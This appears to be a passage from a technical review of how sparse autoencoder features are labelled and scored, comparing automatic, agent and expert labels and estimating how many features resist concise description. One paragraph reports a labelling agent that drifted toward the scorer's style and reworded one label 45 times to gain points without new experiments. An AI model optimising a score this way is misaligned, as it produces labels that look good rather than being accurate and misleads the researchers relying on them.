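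Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent from a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that used tools over several rounds. It could look up excerpts from every part of a feature's activation range, write test sentences and check whether the feature fired, strengthen the feature while the model being studied wrote text, and score its own draft labels. When one feature seemed to respond to the word "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos. The feature did not fire, which showed that it responded to recorded evidence instead. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that its standard method could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 for $1,300. That is less than a tenth of a cent per feature, so the agent cost roughly 450 to 2,000 times as much.

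Finally, expert interpretability researchers wrote labels using Neuronpedia, where they could test their own prompts and steer the model. All three methods produced scored labels for 27 features.

| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
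| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The summary at the top of the post exaggerates how far the experts trailed. It compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the 58% is a detection score and the other two figures are averages over three tests. The experts' average is 67.6%.

Even so, the gap is large, and surprising given that EleutherAI reported in 2024 that language models and people write similar labels. Nearly all of the gap comes from detection and fuzzing, the two tests in which a language model applies the label. On the embedding score, which only compares the content of the label and the excerpt, the experts were within two points of the others.

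### Why did the careful labels score worse?

The clearest evidence comes from feature 1. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label scored 59%, though it was more complete: the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date".

The expert's label covers every excerpt that Delphi's label covers, plus those with "thus far" or "to date". A scorer that applied both labels correctly could do worse with the expert's only on inactive excerpts that contain one of those two phrases. If half the test excerpts were inactive, at least 77% of those would have to contain one of the phrases for the score to fall to 59%. The phrases are much rarer than that in ordinary text, so the scorer must have misapplied the expert's label.

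Delphi's label may still be over-narrow, but not by much, because a label that scores 97.5% on such a test can miss at most 5% of the activating excerpts.

An expert labelled feature 7 as grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. The label held up when the researchers tested it by hand, but it scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An uninformative label would score about 50%, so the scorer must have systematically misjudged this one. The expert's output-based label for feature 11 also did badly.

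Parkhamchuk and Payne think careful labels do worse because they are written to account for weak activations. These make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier than the top examples, so an accurate label needs qualifications that are hard for the scorer to apply.

The agent could see its scores while it worked, and its labels drifted towards Delphi's style. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81. In one run, the agent tested four theories about a feature, then rephrased its label 45 times to try to gain two more points, without running any more experiments. It rarely used the steering tool, because describing a feature's effect on the output didn't raise its score.

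### Do the features set a ceiling?

Parkhamchuk and Payne offer a second explanation for the results. Many features may have no clean one-sentence description, because of absorption, polysemanticity or the splitting of one concept among several features, and all three methods may be close to the best possible score. To examine this, they grouped the 27 features by the share of activation that falls on a single token.

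| Share on the most common token | Features | Best score | Delphi | Agent | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 89.3% | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| 10% to 20% | 5 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Under 10% | 5 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

The best scores fall steadily as features become more diffuse. Parkhamchuk and Payne call their results weak evidence for a ceiling, and they are right to call it weak because the highest of three scores is only a lower bound on what is achievable. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the best-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent. Some of that gain is probably luck, since taking the highest of several noisy scores raises the result even if the labels are no better, but the gain still means that nobody has located the ceiling.

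The experts' scores are poor evidence for it too. The experts scored 70.0% on the most concentrated features, where 91.6% was possible, so the features cannot explain the gap. Their results fit the other reading much better, that the scorer penalises accurate but qualified labels.

The remaining result, the decline in the best scores, fits both readings. A diffuse feature may have no short description, or it may have one that refers to a pattern across many different words, which is harder for a scorer to recognise than a particular word. The size of the decline is also uncertain, because three of the four groups contain only five features.

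### How much do the scores vary from one run to the next?

The 2.2 points between Delphi and the agent are too few to interpret. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much a feature's score changes when researchers alter one choice in the procedure and keep the rest fixed. They summarised the result with the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

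where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across runs. An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time. Values below 0.5 count as poor.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
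| The random selection of excerpts | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| The explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

An ICC of 0.18 means the variance within a feature is about 4.6 times the variance between features. Averaging over repeated runs would reduce the noise, but by the standard formula, raising the ICC to 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability, would take 14 independent selections of excerpts.

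On every test, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. Differences between corpora may reflect real differences in how a feature behaves, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, where this explanation is weaker because both are general collections.

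Averages over many features were much steadier than the scores of individual features. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. The ten features with the highest detection scores on one selection of excerpts, however, overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as would be expected by chance. A comparison of averages can therefore be sound even when individual scores are unreliable, and a single low score does not justify calling a feature unlabellable.

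In the last row, fuzzing scores changed a great deal when a label was merely reworded, so wording alone could have lowered the experts' fuzzing scores by many points. Detection scores hardly changed, which suggests that the experts' low detection scores come more from what careful labels include, such as exceptions and effects on the output, than from how they are worded. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer and one layer of each model, so results may differ with other scorers.

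### Agents that look for counterexamples

Agents do much better on a test that exposes over-broad labels. *SAGE*, the 2025 system that found the "can't" feature behind a label about negative contractions, works in a loop:

1. An explainer reads the ten excerpts that activate the feature most strongly and writes several competing hypotheses.
2. For each hypothesis, the system writes a sentence that should activate the feature and measures whether it does.
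3. Depending on the result, the system accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, refines it or tries another sentence.
4. It combines the accepted hypotheses into a final label, so a polysemantic feature can receive several.

*SAGE* compares its method with Neuronpedia's on 120 features from three models, using GPT-5 to write the labels for both. In the first test, a language model writes sentences from the label alone, and the score is the share that push the feature above half of its highest known activation. Averaged over the 12 layers tested, SAGE scored 0.59 and Neuronpedia's method 0.30. In the second test, a simulator predicts activations on existing excerpts, and the gain was smaller, with an average correlation of 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method.

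The two tests catch different mistakes. An over-broad label fails the first because many sentences that fit it do not activate the feature. The second is less likely to catch such a label because it uses excerpts with high, medium and low activations, which contain few near misses. Detection and fuzzing with random negatives share that weakness, which may be partly why Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could not beat Delphi. The agents also ran on different models, so the choice of test is not the only possible explanation.

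*SAGE* has an advantage in the first test because its loop selects labels by nearly the same criterion. Even so, in the two deepest layers tested in Qwen3-4B, only 23% and 28% of the sentences activated the feature strongly enough.

Later work reports further gains. The agent in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 13.1 percentage points higher than *SAGE* on a test of input descriptions. Of the features it could interpret reliably, 70.7% had different meanings on the input and output sides, so a complete label for these would need two parts. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports an improvement over one-shot labels on Gemma 2 models. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* hypothesises that some features may seem uninterpretable only because most studies settle for a single attempt.

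Another option is to train the labeller, which *SAEExplainer* does using feedback from the feature's activations. Three people each read labels for 50 features and chose which of two similar texts would activate each feature. They chose correctly more often with *SAEExplainer*'s labels than with those from other methods, so the benefit does not depend on having a language model score the labels.

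### Is the label at fault, or the feature?

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, propose four measures that help to tell a bad label from a difficult feature:

- *Clarity* compares activations on new text written from the label with those on random text. The score is $|2\,\text{AUC}-1|$, so 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.
- *Responsiveness* asks the same question about existing text, which a language model has rated for whether the labelled concept is present.
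- *Purity* measures how exclusively the strongest activations fall on text that contains the concept.
- *Faithfulness* measures how much more often the concept appears in the model's output when the researchers change the feature's activation.

One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the activating text does contain the word "belt". Clarity was low because new sentences about belts did not activate the feature. This combination suggests that the label is at fault. For another feature, the label captured the main concept but purity was low, and Puri and colleagues conclude that the feature is polysemantic.

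The second diagnosis is less secure than the first. Low purity means the feature fires strongly on text the label leaves out, which also happens when a general feature has an over-narrow label. Widening the label would help to tell which explanation is right. If purity rises and clarity does not fall, the label was too narrow. Kim and colleagues leave this kind of diagnosis to human experts.

Puri and colleagues used the same measures to test how much various changes to the procedure help, using 1,000 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

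| Change | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer: Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o | 0.50 to 0.61 | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.73 |
| Excerpts shown: 5 to 50 | 0.56 to 0.60 | 0.77 to 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| Worked examples in the prompt: none to 20 | 0.53 to 0.61 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.73 |
| Features in the dictionary: 16,000 to 65,000 | 0.57 to 0.46 | 0.78 to 0.71 | 0.69 to 0.66 |

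A better explainer helps, but quadrupling the dictionary size lowers clarity by as much as upgrading from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o raises it. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, so the explainer has to find a more exact description. These explainers date from 2024, and newer ones may find that description more often.

Neuronpedia's labels for the smaller dictionary had a clarity of 0.43, compared with 0.57 for labels that Puri and colleagues produced with a revised prompt and cleaner data. Puri and colleagues had used *FADE* to improve that prompt, which gives their labels some advantage, but a good part of the problem with existing public labels evidently comes from how people made them.

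### A structured language instead of prose

A label can also fail because English is vague. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces prose labels with a small formal language. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches all forms of a word, and a *field* matches a category such as colours. Labels can combine these in sequence, list alternatives, mark a part as optional or restrict a pattern to a context. A feature for times in the afternoon and evening becomes `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. The expert's label for the "so far" feature could become `[:symbol so far:]|[:symbol thus far:]|[:symbol to date:]`, where `|` separates the alternatives.

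On features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, the structured labels were about as accurate as prose labels. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for prose labels from a method based on that of Paulo and colleagues. Given a new selection of excerpts for the same feature, the explainer produced an identical structured label 33.6% of the time, but never an identical label with that prose method.

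Boggust and colleagues also asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would activate a feature and a near miss that would not. On 9 of 12 features, participants separated the two at least as well with structured labels as with prose labels. One prose label included the remark that "expected to" often indicates a prediction about the future. A participant took this as a condition for activation and wrote a near miss that merely mentioned the phrase, but the feature activated strongly on it.

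In other cases, the shorter label did worse. The structured label for one feature was "days of the week", so participants wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The prose label also mentioned specific events and led people to write longer phrases, which worked better.

The study used features that both kinds of label described accurately, so it shows how well a format conveys a known pattern, not whether it can help label a difficult feature. Boggust and colleagues found that for heavily polysemantic features, labels in the notation were often incoherent lists, such as "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow. Language models also sometimes misread the notation, which they had learned from a short description in the prompt.

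### Scoring features without any label

If the labels and the scorer both introduce errors, researchers can leave out the label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) count a feature as interpretable if a person can learn its pattern from examples and recognise new ones, even if its meaning doesn't fit into a few words.

Their main test is *intruder detection*. The evaluator sees five excerpts with some tokens marked. Four activate the feature with similar strength, and the fifth activates other features but not this one. The evaluator has to find the fifth, and a random guess is right 20% of the time. A feature cannot pass on its strongest examples alone, because the tests draw on every tenth of the activation range.

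The two researchers did the test themselves on 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time among the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, which is not far above chance.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features correlated at 0.84 with the human scores. They correlated less strongly with scores that depend on a label, at 0.74 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. Squaring 0.59 gives 0.35, so detection scores account for only about a third of the variation in how recognisable a feature is from examples.

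Cases where the scores disagree could help locate the fault. If people reliably find the intruder but every label scores badly, the feature has a recognisable pattern, and the labeller, the scorer or the format is at fault. If people cannot find the intruder even with the examples in front of them, a better label is unlikely to help, although longer excerpts or evidence about the output might.

However, intruder detection doesn't test a feature's boundaries strictly. The intruder usually isn't very similar to the activating excerpts, so a feature that fires on "can't" but not on "won't" could pass even if nobody noticed the restriction. Passing shows that the activating excerpts have something in common, but gives little evidence of how precisely anyone could state it.

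### When does a longer label become a list?

Automatic labels are typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A longer label has room for exceptions, but also gives the reader more to remember and apply. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, offer a way to weigh length against accuracy. They treat an SAE as a code for sending a model's activations to someone else and prefer the code that needs the fewest bits at a given level of accuracy. If $L_0$ features out of $D$ are active at a token, the message needs at most about

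$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits, where $B$ is the number of bits for the strength of each activation and $\log_2 D$ is the number needed to identify the feature.

At $B=7$ bits per activation value, an SAE for GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 needs about 1,405 bits per token, while sending the model's 768 activations directly takes 5,376. A dictionary with a separate feature for every possible 128-token passage would have only one active feature, but it would take about 1,999 bits to identify that feature and 7 to give its value, for a total of 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, which is the product of the two terms instead of their sum, but the SAE's code is the shortest with either figure. Every feature in the passage dictionary would have a perfect description, namely its own passage, but the dictionary would have memorised the data without explaining it.

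This calculation concerns the SAE's numbers, not the wording of labels, but the reasoning carries over. Suppose the cost of a label is the bits for its words plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. A word chosen from 50,000 equally likely ones costs 15.6 bits. Pointing out $m$ missed activations among $N$ tokens costs about

$$m\left(\log_2\frac{N}{m}+1.44\right)$$

bits when $m$ is small compared with $N$. In an invented corpus of one million tokens, a feature fires 200 times: 180 times in "so far", 12 times in "thus far" and 8 times in "to date". It fires on every occurrence of these phrases.

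| Label | Bits for the words | Missed activations | Bits for the misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 2,746 | 2,746 |
| "so far" | 31 | 20 | 341 | 372 |
| "so far or thus far" | 78 | 8 | 147 | 225 |
| "so far, thus far or to date" | 109 | 0 | 0 | 109 |

The first two words reduce the total number of bits far more than all the rest, but the complete label still gives the lowest total. If the feature also fired once on some other three-word phrase, including that phrase in the label would add 47 bits and remove about 21, so it would be better to leave it out. By this standard, the expert's label for the real "so far" feature could be the better one, even though it scored 38.5 points lower on detection.

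The rule depends on the size of the corpus. In a corpus 100 times as large, a phrase that occurred once would occur about 100 times, and adding it to the label would shorten the total description. With enough text, the same is true of any exception that keeps recurring, so description length alone sets no fixed limit on a label's length. The limit has to come from how much readers are willing to read and able to remember.

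Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature on its own. Absorption can break this condition. The "sta" feature apparently skips "state" because another feature covers that word. A label with dozens of such exceptions would depend on much of the rest of the dictionary.

A list can be a good label. The names of the seven days would describe a days-of-the-week feature well, because the list is complete and will still be right on new text. A list of tokens copied from the excerpts may fit those excerpts equally well but miss most of what activates the feature elsewhere. Researchers can distinguish the two by writing the label from one half of a feature's activations and measuring its precision and recall on documents from the other half. If recall drops sharply on the second half and recovers only when they add more items, the label is just a list of examples.

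## What share of a feature dictionary resists a concise description?

Published estimates of the share of features without a recognisable pattern range from about one in seven to almost half, but they come from different dictionaries and use different tests. Researchers have counted either labels that fail a check or features in which a reader sees no pattern. None of the estimates measures unlabellable features in the strict sense, which would require searching for the best possible label within a stated length.

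Any such figure depends on several choices:

- **The features counted.** The total can include all features, only those that fire, or features weighted by how often they fire. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 features from a dictionary of one million and could test 2,061 of them. The labels of 1,347 scored at least 0.9, which is 65% of the features they tested but 13% of those they drew.
- **The threshold.** In the intruder test of Paulo and Belrose, the share of recognisable features is 33% with a cut-off of 80% accuracy, and 86% with a cut-off of 30%.
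- **The length of the label.** A limit of three words rules out exceptions that a limit of 30 would allow.
- **The judge.** People and language models disagree about labels, and so do individual experts.
- **The model, the layer and the size of the dictionary.** Puri and colleagues, for example, got less accurate labels from a larger dictionary for the same layer.

### Three experts sort 16,384 features

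Kim and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to sort a whole dictionary. They used an SAE with 16,384 features for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, about three quarters of the way through the model. For each feature they collected 20 excerpts, five from each quartile of activation strength. They had three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each write a label, and gave every label separate detection, fuzzing and embedding scores.

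Three interpretability researchers then worked separately with a visual tool called DECODE. Each had a half-hour tutorial and about two hours to put every feature into one of five categories. They worked in three stages:

1. They compared pairs of features with similar decoder directions and looked for pairs that divide one concept arbitrarily, such as the "sta" and "state" features described earlier.
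2. They took the remaining features one at a time and judged whether the labels matched the pattern in the excerpts.
3. If the labels did not match, they decided whether the labels had missed a pattern or the excerpts had none.

Nobody can read 16,384 features in two hours, so at each stage the tool trained a classifier on the expert's decisions and applied it to the remaining features. For single features, the classifier used a short profile that included the label scores, how closely the three labels agreed, and some activation statistics. The tool also suggested what the expert should read next, starting with typical cases, then cases near the classifier's decision boundary, and finally cases on which several classifiers disagreed.

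| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels capture the pattern that the excerpts share | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy activation | The excerpts have no coherent pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Missed syntax | The labels leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
| Missed context | The labels leave out a shared topic, domain or tone | 4% | 1% | 4% |
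| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept without a clear boundary | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Kim and colleagues attribute noisy activation and incoherent splitting to the SAE, and the two "missed" categories to the explainer. On that reading, the SAE accounts for 84% to 90% of the failures, depending on the expert. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the SAE would address most failures and that better explainer prompts would not.

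#### How far can the 45% be trusted?

The experts assigned final categories by hand to only 88, 85 and 106 features, less than 1% of the dictionary. Of these, 18% to 24% were noisy. That share roughly doubled after the tool sorted the rest.

The lower figure is not a fair estimate either, because the hand-judged features are not a random sample. The tool picked many of them because they were hard to classify. The procedure also favoured well-explained features, because a feature got its final category as soon as an expert approved its labels in the second stage, while a feature with poor labels got one by hand only if the expert also judged it in the third stage.

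To check the results, one of the authors categorised the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand, with help from the language model Claude Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues used these categories as the standard and measured agreement with it by macro-F1. For each category,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of features placed in the category that belong there, and $R$ is the share of features belonging there that were placed in it. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the five categories. The experts' own judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the labels that the tool propagated from them scored between 0.23 and 0.29.

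Those propagated scores are poor, but the division between well-explained and noisy features may still be useful. Missed syntax and missed context account for only 16 and 11 of the 233 features, yet each counts as much in the average as the large categories. A classifier with an $F_1$ of 0.6 on the two large categories and zero on the other three would score $(0.6+0.6)/5=0.24$. The 233 features also include many that the tool selected as difficult, so the propagated labels may be more accurate on the rest of the dictionary.

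A rough calculation shows how much these errors could matter. Each expert's complete set of labels, including the propagated ones, identified between 67% and 87% of the noisy features in the reference set and between 55% and 75% of the well-explained ones. Take the midpoints, 77% and 65%, and suppose that there are only these two categories, so that the other 35% of well-explained features end up as noisy. If the true share of noisy features is $n$, a measured share of 45% means that

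$$0.77n+0.35(1-n)=0.45$$

which gives $n\approx 0.24$. If the error rates on ordinary features are half as large, $n\approx 0.39$. Neither number deserves much confidence, since the standard is itself one person's reading, but both suggest that 45% is more likely to be too high than too low.

The near-even split may also be partly due to the tool's settings. In the second stage, the tool automatically marks a feature's labels as inadequate if their average score falls below a threshold. If the expert keeps the default threshold, this splits the features roughly in half. The third stage can change the split, but a final result near 50% is less informative because the process started there.

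For the same reason, the agreement between the three experts is weaker evidence than it looks. They used the same tool with the same default settings, and their classifiers used the same profiles. On features that more than one of them had judged by hand, their agreement was moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa between 0.48 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). They differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones, the decision that most affects the share. Their totals for missed syntax ranged from 70 features to 1,187, and each total was based on between three and six features judged by hand.

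#### What else could "noisy" contain?

An expert who sees no pattern in 20 excerpts may have missed one. In the third stage, the experts spent about a minute on each feature. One expert at first rejected the labels for feature 10361, which described it as responding to something missing, because few of the excerpts seemed to fit. On closer inspection, the expert found that the excerpts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and moved the feature to the well-explained group.

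Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic and output-centric features may need their own category. Excerpts for the Socrates and Los Angeles feature would have no single theme, nor would those for the feature that promotes words about reputation. Output-centric features could be fairly common in this dictionary, because layer 31 is late in the model, and Paulo and colleagues found that effects on the output are easier to describe in late layers. Features that track position would also look noisy if the excerpts do not include their position in the text.

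The tool gave the experts no way to test such possibilities. One asked for a box where they could type new text and see whether the feature fired. Without one, the experts could not check a feature's limits or confirm that a strange collection of excerpts really followed no rule.

Some features in the well-explained group may have labels that are too broad. The experts compared each label with text on which the feature fires, which mainly tests recall. Only the automatic scores used text on which the feature does not fire, and that text was random, so it would seldom expose an over-broad label. Two of the three experts also gave those scores little or no weight.

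#### What happens without the experts?

Kim and colleagues also tried a rule that only applied the tool's default thresholds to the scores. It correctly classified 84% of the well-explained features in the reference set but only 10% of the noisy ones, and it classified 58% of the noisy ones as well explained. Stricter thresholds would have passed fewer noisy features but rejected more good labels.

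A share based on automatic scores can therefore be far too optimistic, at least by these reviewers' standard. It can also be too pessimistic, and the two errors do not necessarily cancel out. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, the scorers gave low marks to careful labels that held up when people tested them.

### Why a failed label is not an unlabellable feature

The other recent hand count is smaller but more direct, because Parkhamchuk and Payne judged every label themselves instead of relying on a classifier. They found fault with 19 of 50 labels from the standard software, or 38% (95% interval about 26% to 52%).

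However, it describes the software's labels. Describing a feature's output, shortening a long label or correcting a wrong one could fix most of the recorded faults without changing the SAE.

If a label passes the check, its feature has at least one adequate short description. Since 31 of the 50 labels passed, at most 38% of this sample can be unlabellable by Parkhamchuk and Payne's standard, and the true share is lower if any of the 19 failed labels can be repaired. This limit could be too low, because a tester may have overlooked text that would have disproved a label.

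This result is hard to reconcile with a dictionary in which 45% of the features are noise. A random sample of 50 features from such a dictionary should contain 22 or 23 noisy ones, and at least as many labels should fail. Sampling error could explain a gap of that size. The dictionaries also differ, since Parkhamchuk and Payne studied layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Some features that the experts using DECODE called noise might also have turned out to have a pattern if the experts had been able to run tests.

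### Human ratings from 2023 and 2024

Older studies are often cited as evidence that most features are interpretable. In the blind ratings that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023, one author scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. He formed an interpretation of each unit and rated five things:

- his confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3);
- how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it (0 to 5);
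- how well the tokens that the unit promotes fitted it (0 to 3);
- whether any promoted tokens that did not fit had clearly weaker effects than those that did (0 or 1);
- how specific the interpretation was (0 to 3).

The median total for features was 12, so at least half of the rated feature intervals passed the team's mark of 8. This is a share of intervals rather than features, and a single feature can be clear in its strong intervals and unclear in its weak ones. Equal intervals also give extra weight to the rare strong activations, which fit their explanations best.

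Bricken and colleagues excluded 11% of the dictionary's 4,096 features before choosing which ones to rate. Of the excluded features, 168 were dead, and the other 292 fired on fewer than one in a million examples and behaved oddly in other ways. The language model they studied had a single layer, so the result may be weak evidence about the middle layers of a large model.

The 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet provides even less evidence about how many features resist a concise description. Templeton and colleagues inspected random samples of 50 features and 50 neurons by hand and found the neurons much less interpretable, because they typically fired in several unrelated contexts. They did not report a rating scale or how many features passed. A larger comparison, of 100 features with 100 neurons, used Claude 3 Opus instead of human raters to write the labels and predict activations. Both comparisons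 support the claim that features are easier to interpret than neurons, but a large share of features could still lack a good label.

### High scores from networks that have learned nothing

A high label score is usually taken as a sign that the SAE has found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by labelling features from models that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

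- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a model with random values for all its weights, matched to the average and spread of the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained model's original token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token on entry;
- a control, the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

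Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B both to write the labels and to do the fuzzing test with those labels. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised scores differed more in the smallest models. The results were similar when they varied the size and sparsity of the SAEs for one of the smaller models, and when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text.

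A random network can produce features that are easy to label because it still receives real words. Suppose its input is a sum of a few directions, one for each property of the text that is present:

$$\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, and $\mathbf{z}$ is a sparse list of strengths, meaning that most of them are zero. If the network multiplies $D\mathbf{z}$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is $(WD)\mathbf{z}$. This changes the directions but not $\mathbf{z}$, so an SAE may be able to recover $\mathbf{z}$. Real networks also contain non-linear steps such as ReLU. Heap and colleagues found that these steps can preserve or even strengthen the sparse structure in small artificial examples. They do not establish which effect explains the results in language models.

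The features from the randomised models were mostly simpler. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread tended to grow in later layers. In randomised ones it was generally lower and did not grow in the same way, so many features fired on one word or a few. For example, the strongest excerpts for one feature of an untrained model contained "trainers", meaning coaches, training equipment or sports shoes. The label "the word 'trainers'" would describe all of these excerpts, but the explainer wrote a long one about people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations.

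In randomised models, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to score lower. The trained model also had features that fired on many different tokens but still scored well. Heap and colleagues see these as the more complex features that only a trained model produces. They say that the spread over tokens doesn't directly measure how abstract a feature is, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

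Bricken and colleagues had reached a more favourable result in 2023 with their one-layer model. After they shuffled its weights, the SAE found many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", but the researchers could make little sense of the others. The two results are compatible because people read the features in the 2023 test, and the gap in automatic scores is also wider for small models.

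Given these findings, a researcher would be wrong to treat the share of features with high-scoring labels as the share of a model's learned computation that people can now describe. A feature of a random network that fires on "papers" does have a concise description, so it counts as labellable. A dictionary full of single-word features could have a very high share of labellable features and reveal little beyond which words are in the text.

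Subtracting the random model's pass rate from the trained model's does not show how much training changed the features. Suppose 70% of the features in a trained model pass and 65% of those in a randomised copy do. Training might have replaced most of the single-token features with complex ones that pass at almost the same rate, or it might have changed very little. To tell which, researchers would have to report pass rates for both models, separating features that fire on one token from those that fire on many.

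### Comparing the estimates

| Source and model | Features counted | Criterion | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | All 16,384 | Labels match the pattern in 20 excerpts | Three experts, with classifiers for over 99% of features | 45–51% well explained, 43–46% noisy |
| Kim and colleagues, hand judgements only | 85 to 106 per expert, mostly suggested by the tool | The same | Three experts | 47–58% well explained, 18–24% noisy |
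| Parkhamchuk and Payne, Gemma 2 2B | First 50 of 16,000 | Label is accurate, brief and withstands tests | The researchers | 38% of labels fail |
| Paulo and Belrose, SmolLM2 135M | 56 | A person can find the excerpt that does not belong | The researchers | 33% of features above 80% accuracy, 14% below 30% |
| Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model | Features left after removing dead and very rare ones | More than 8 points for an activation interval | One author, blind to the type of unit | At least half of intervals pass |
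| Tian and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 2,061 testable features out of 10,000 drawn | Automatic label score of at least 0.9 | A language model | 65% pass |

The numbers in the last column measure different things, so they cannot be averaged. Paulo and Belrose's 14% is probably the closest to answering this section's question. It is the share of features whose pattern people could barely recognise, regardless of how the features were labelled. But this is only eight of 56 features, so the true share in that dictionary could plausibly be from about 7% to 26%. A person could also pass their test without knowing a feature's exact limits.

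Every estimate in the table weights each feature (or interval) equally, so none measures what share of the activations in ordinary text comes from features without a good label. That share could be considerably larger than the table's estimates, because dense features activate often and Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of them.

The models in the table all date from 2024 or earlier and are much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The share could have risen or fallen since then. Better explainers find patterns that older ones missed, but larger models probably represent more concepts, and the larger dictionaries needed to capture them have tended to produce features that are harder to label exactly.

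### The part that no feature represents

Even if every feature in a dictionary had a perfect label, the labels would not describe everything in the model's activations, because an SAE reconstructs them only approximately. The part it leaves out belongs to no feature, so none of the counts above include it.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this part for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAEs of different sizes with about 60 features active at a time. The share of variance that an SAE with $W$ features fails to explain was close to

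$$0.186+2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

| Features in the dictionary | Unexplained variance, from the formula |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 131,072 | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% |
| No limit | 19% |

The last row assumes that the trend continues far beyond the tested sizes. If it does, adding features at this level of sparsity will never remove more than about two fifths of the error that remains at 16,384 features.

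Part of this error may consist of concepts the dictionary has no feature for yet. A linear formula can predict about half of the error from the model's activations, and Engels and colleagues argue that the missing concepts are mostly in this half. The rest, equal to about 12% of the total variance, stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew. When the researchers trained new SAEs on each half separately, the one for the unpredictable half reconstructed its data less accurately and had features that were harder to interpret. Leaving out the unpredictable half still worsens the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

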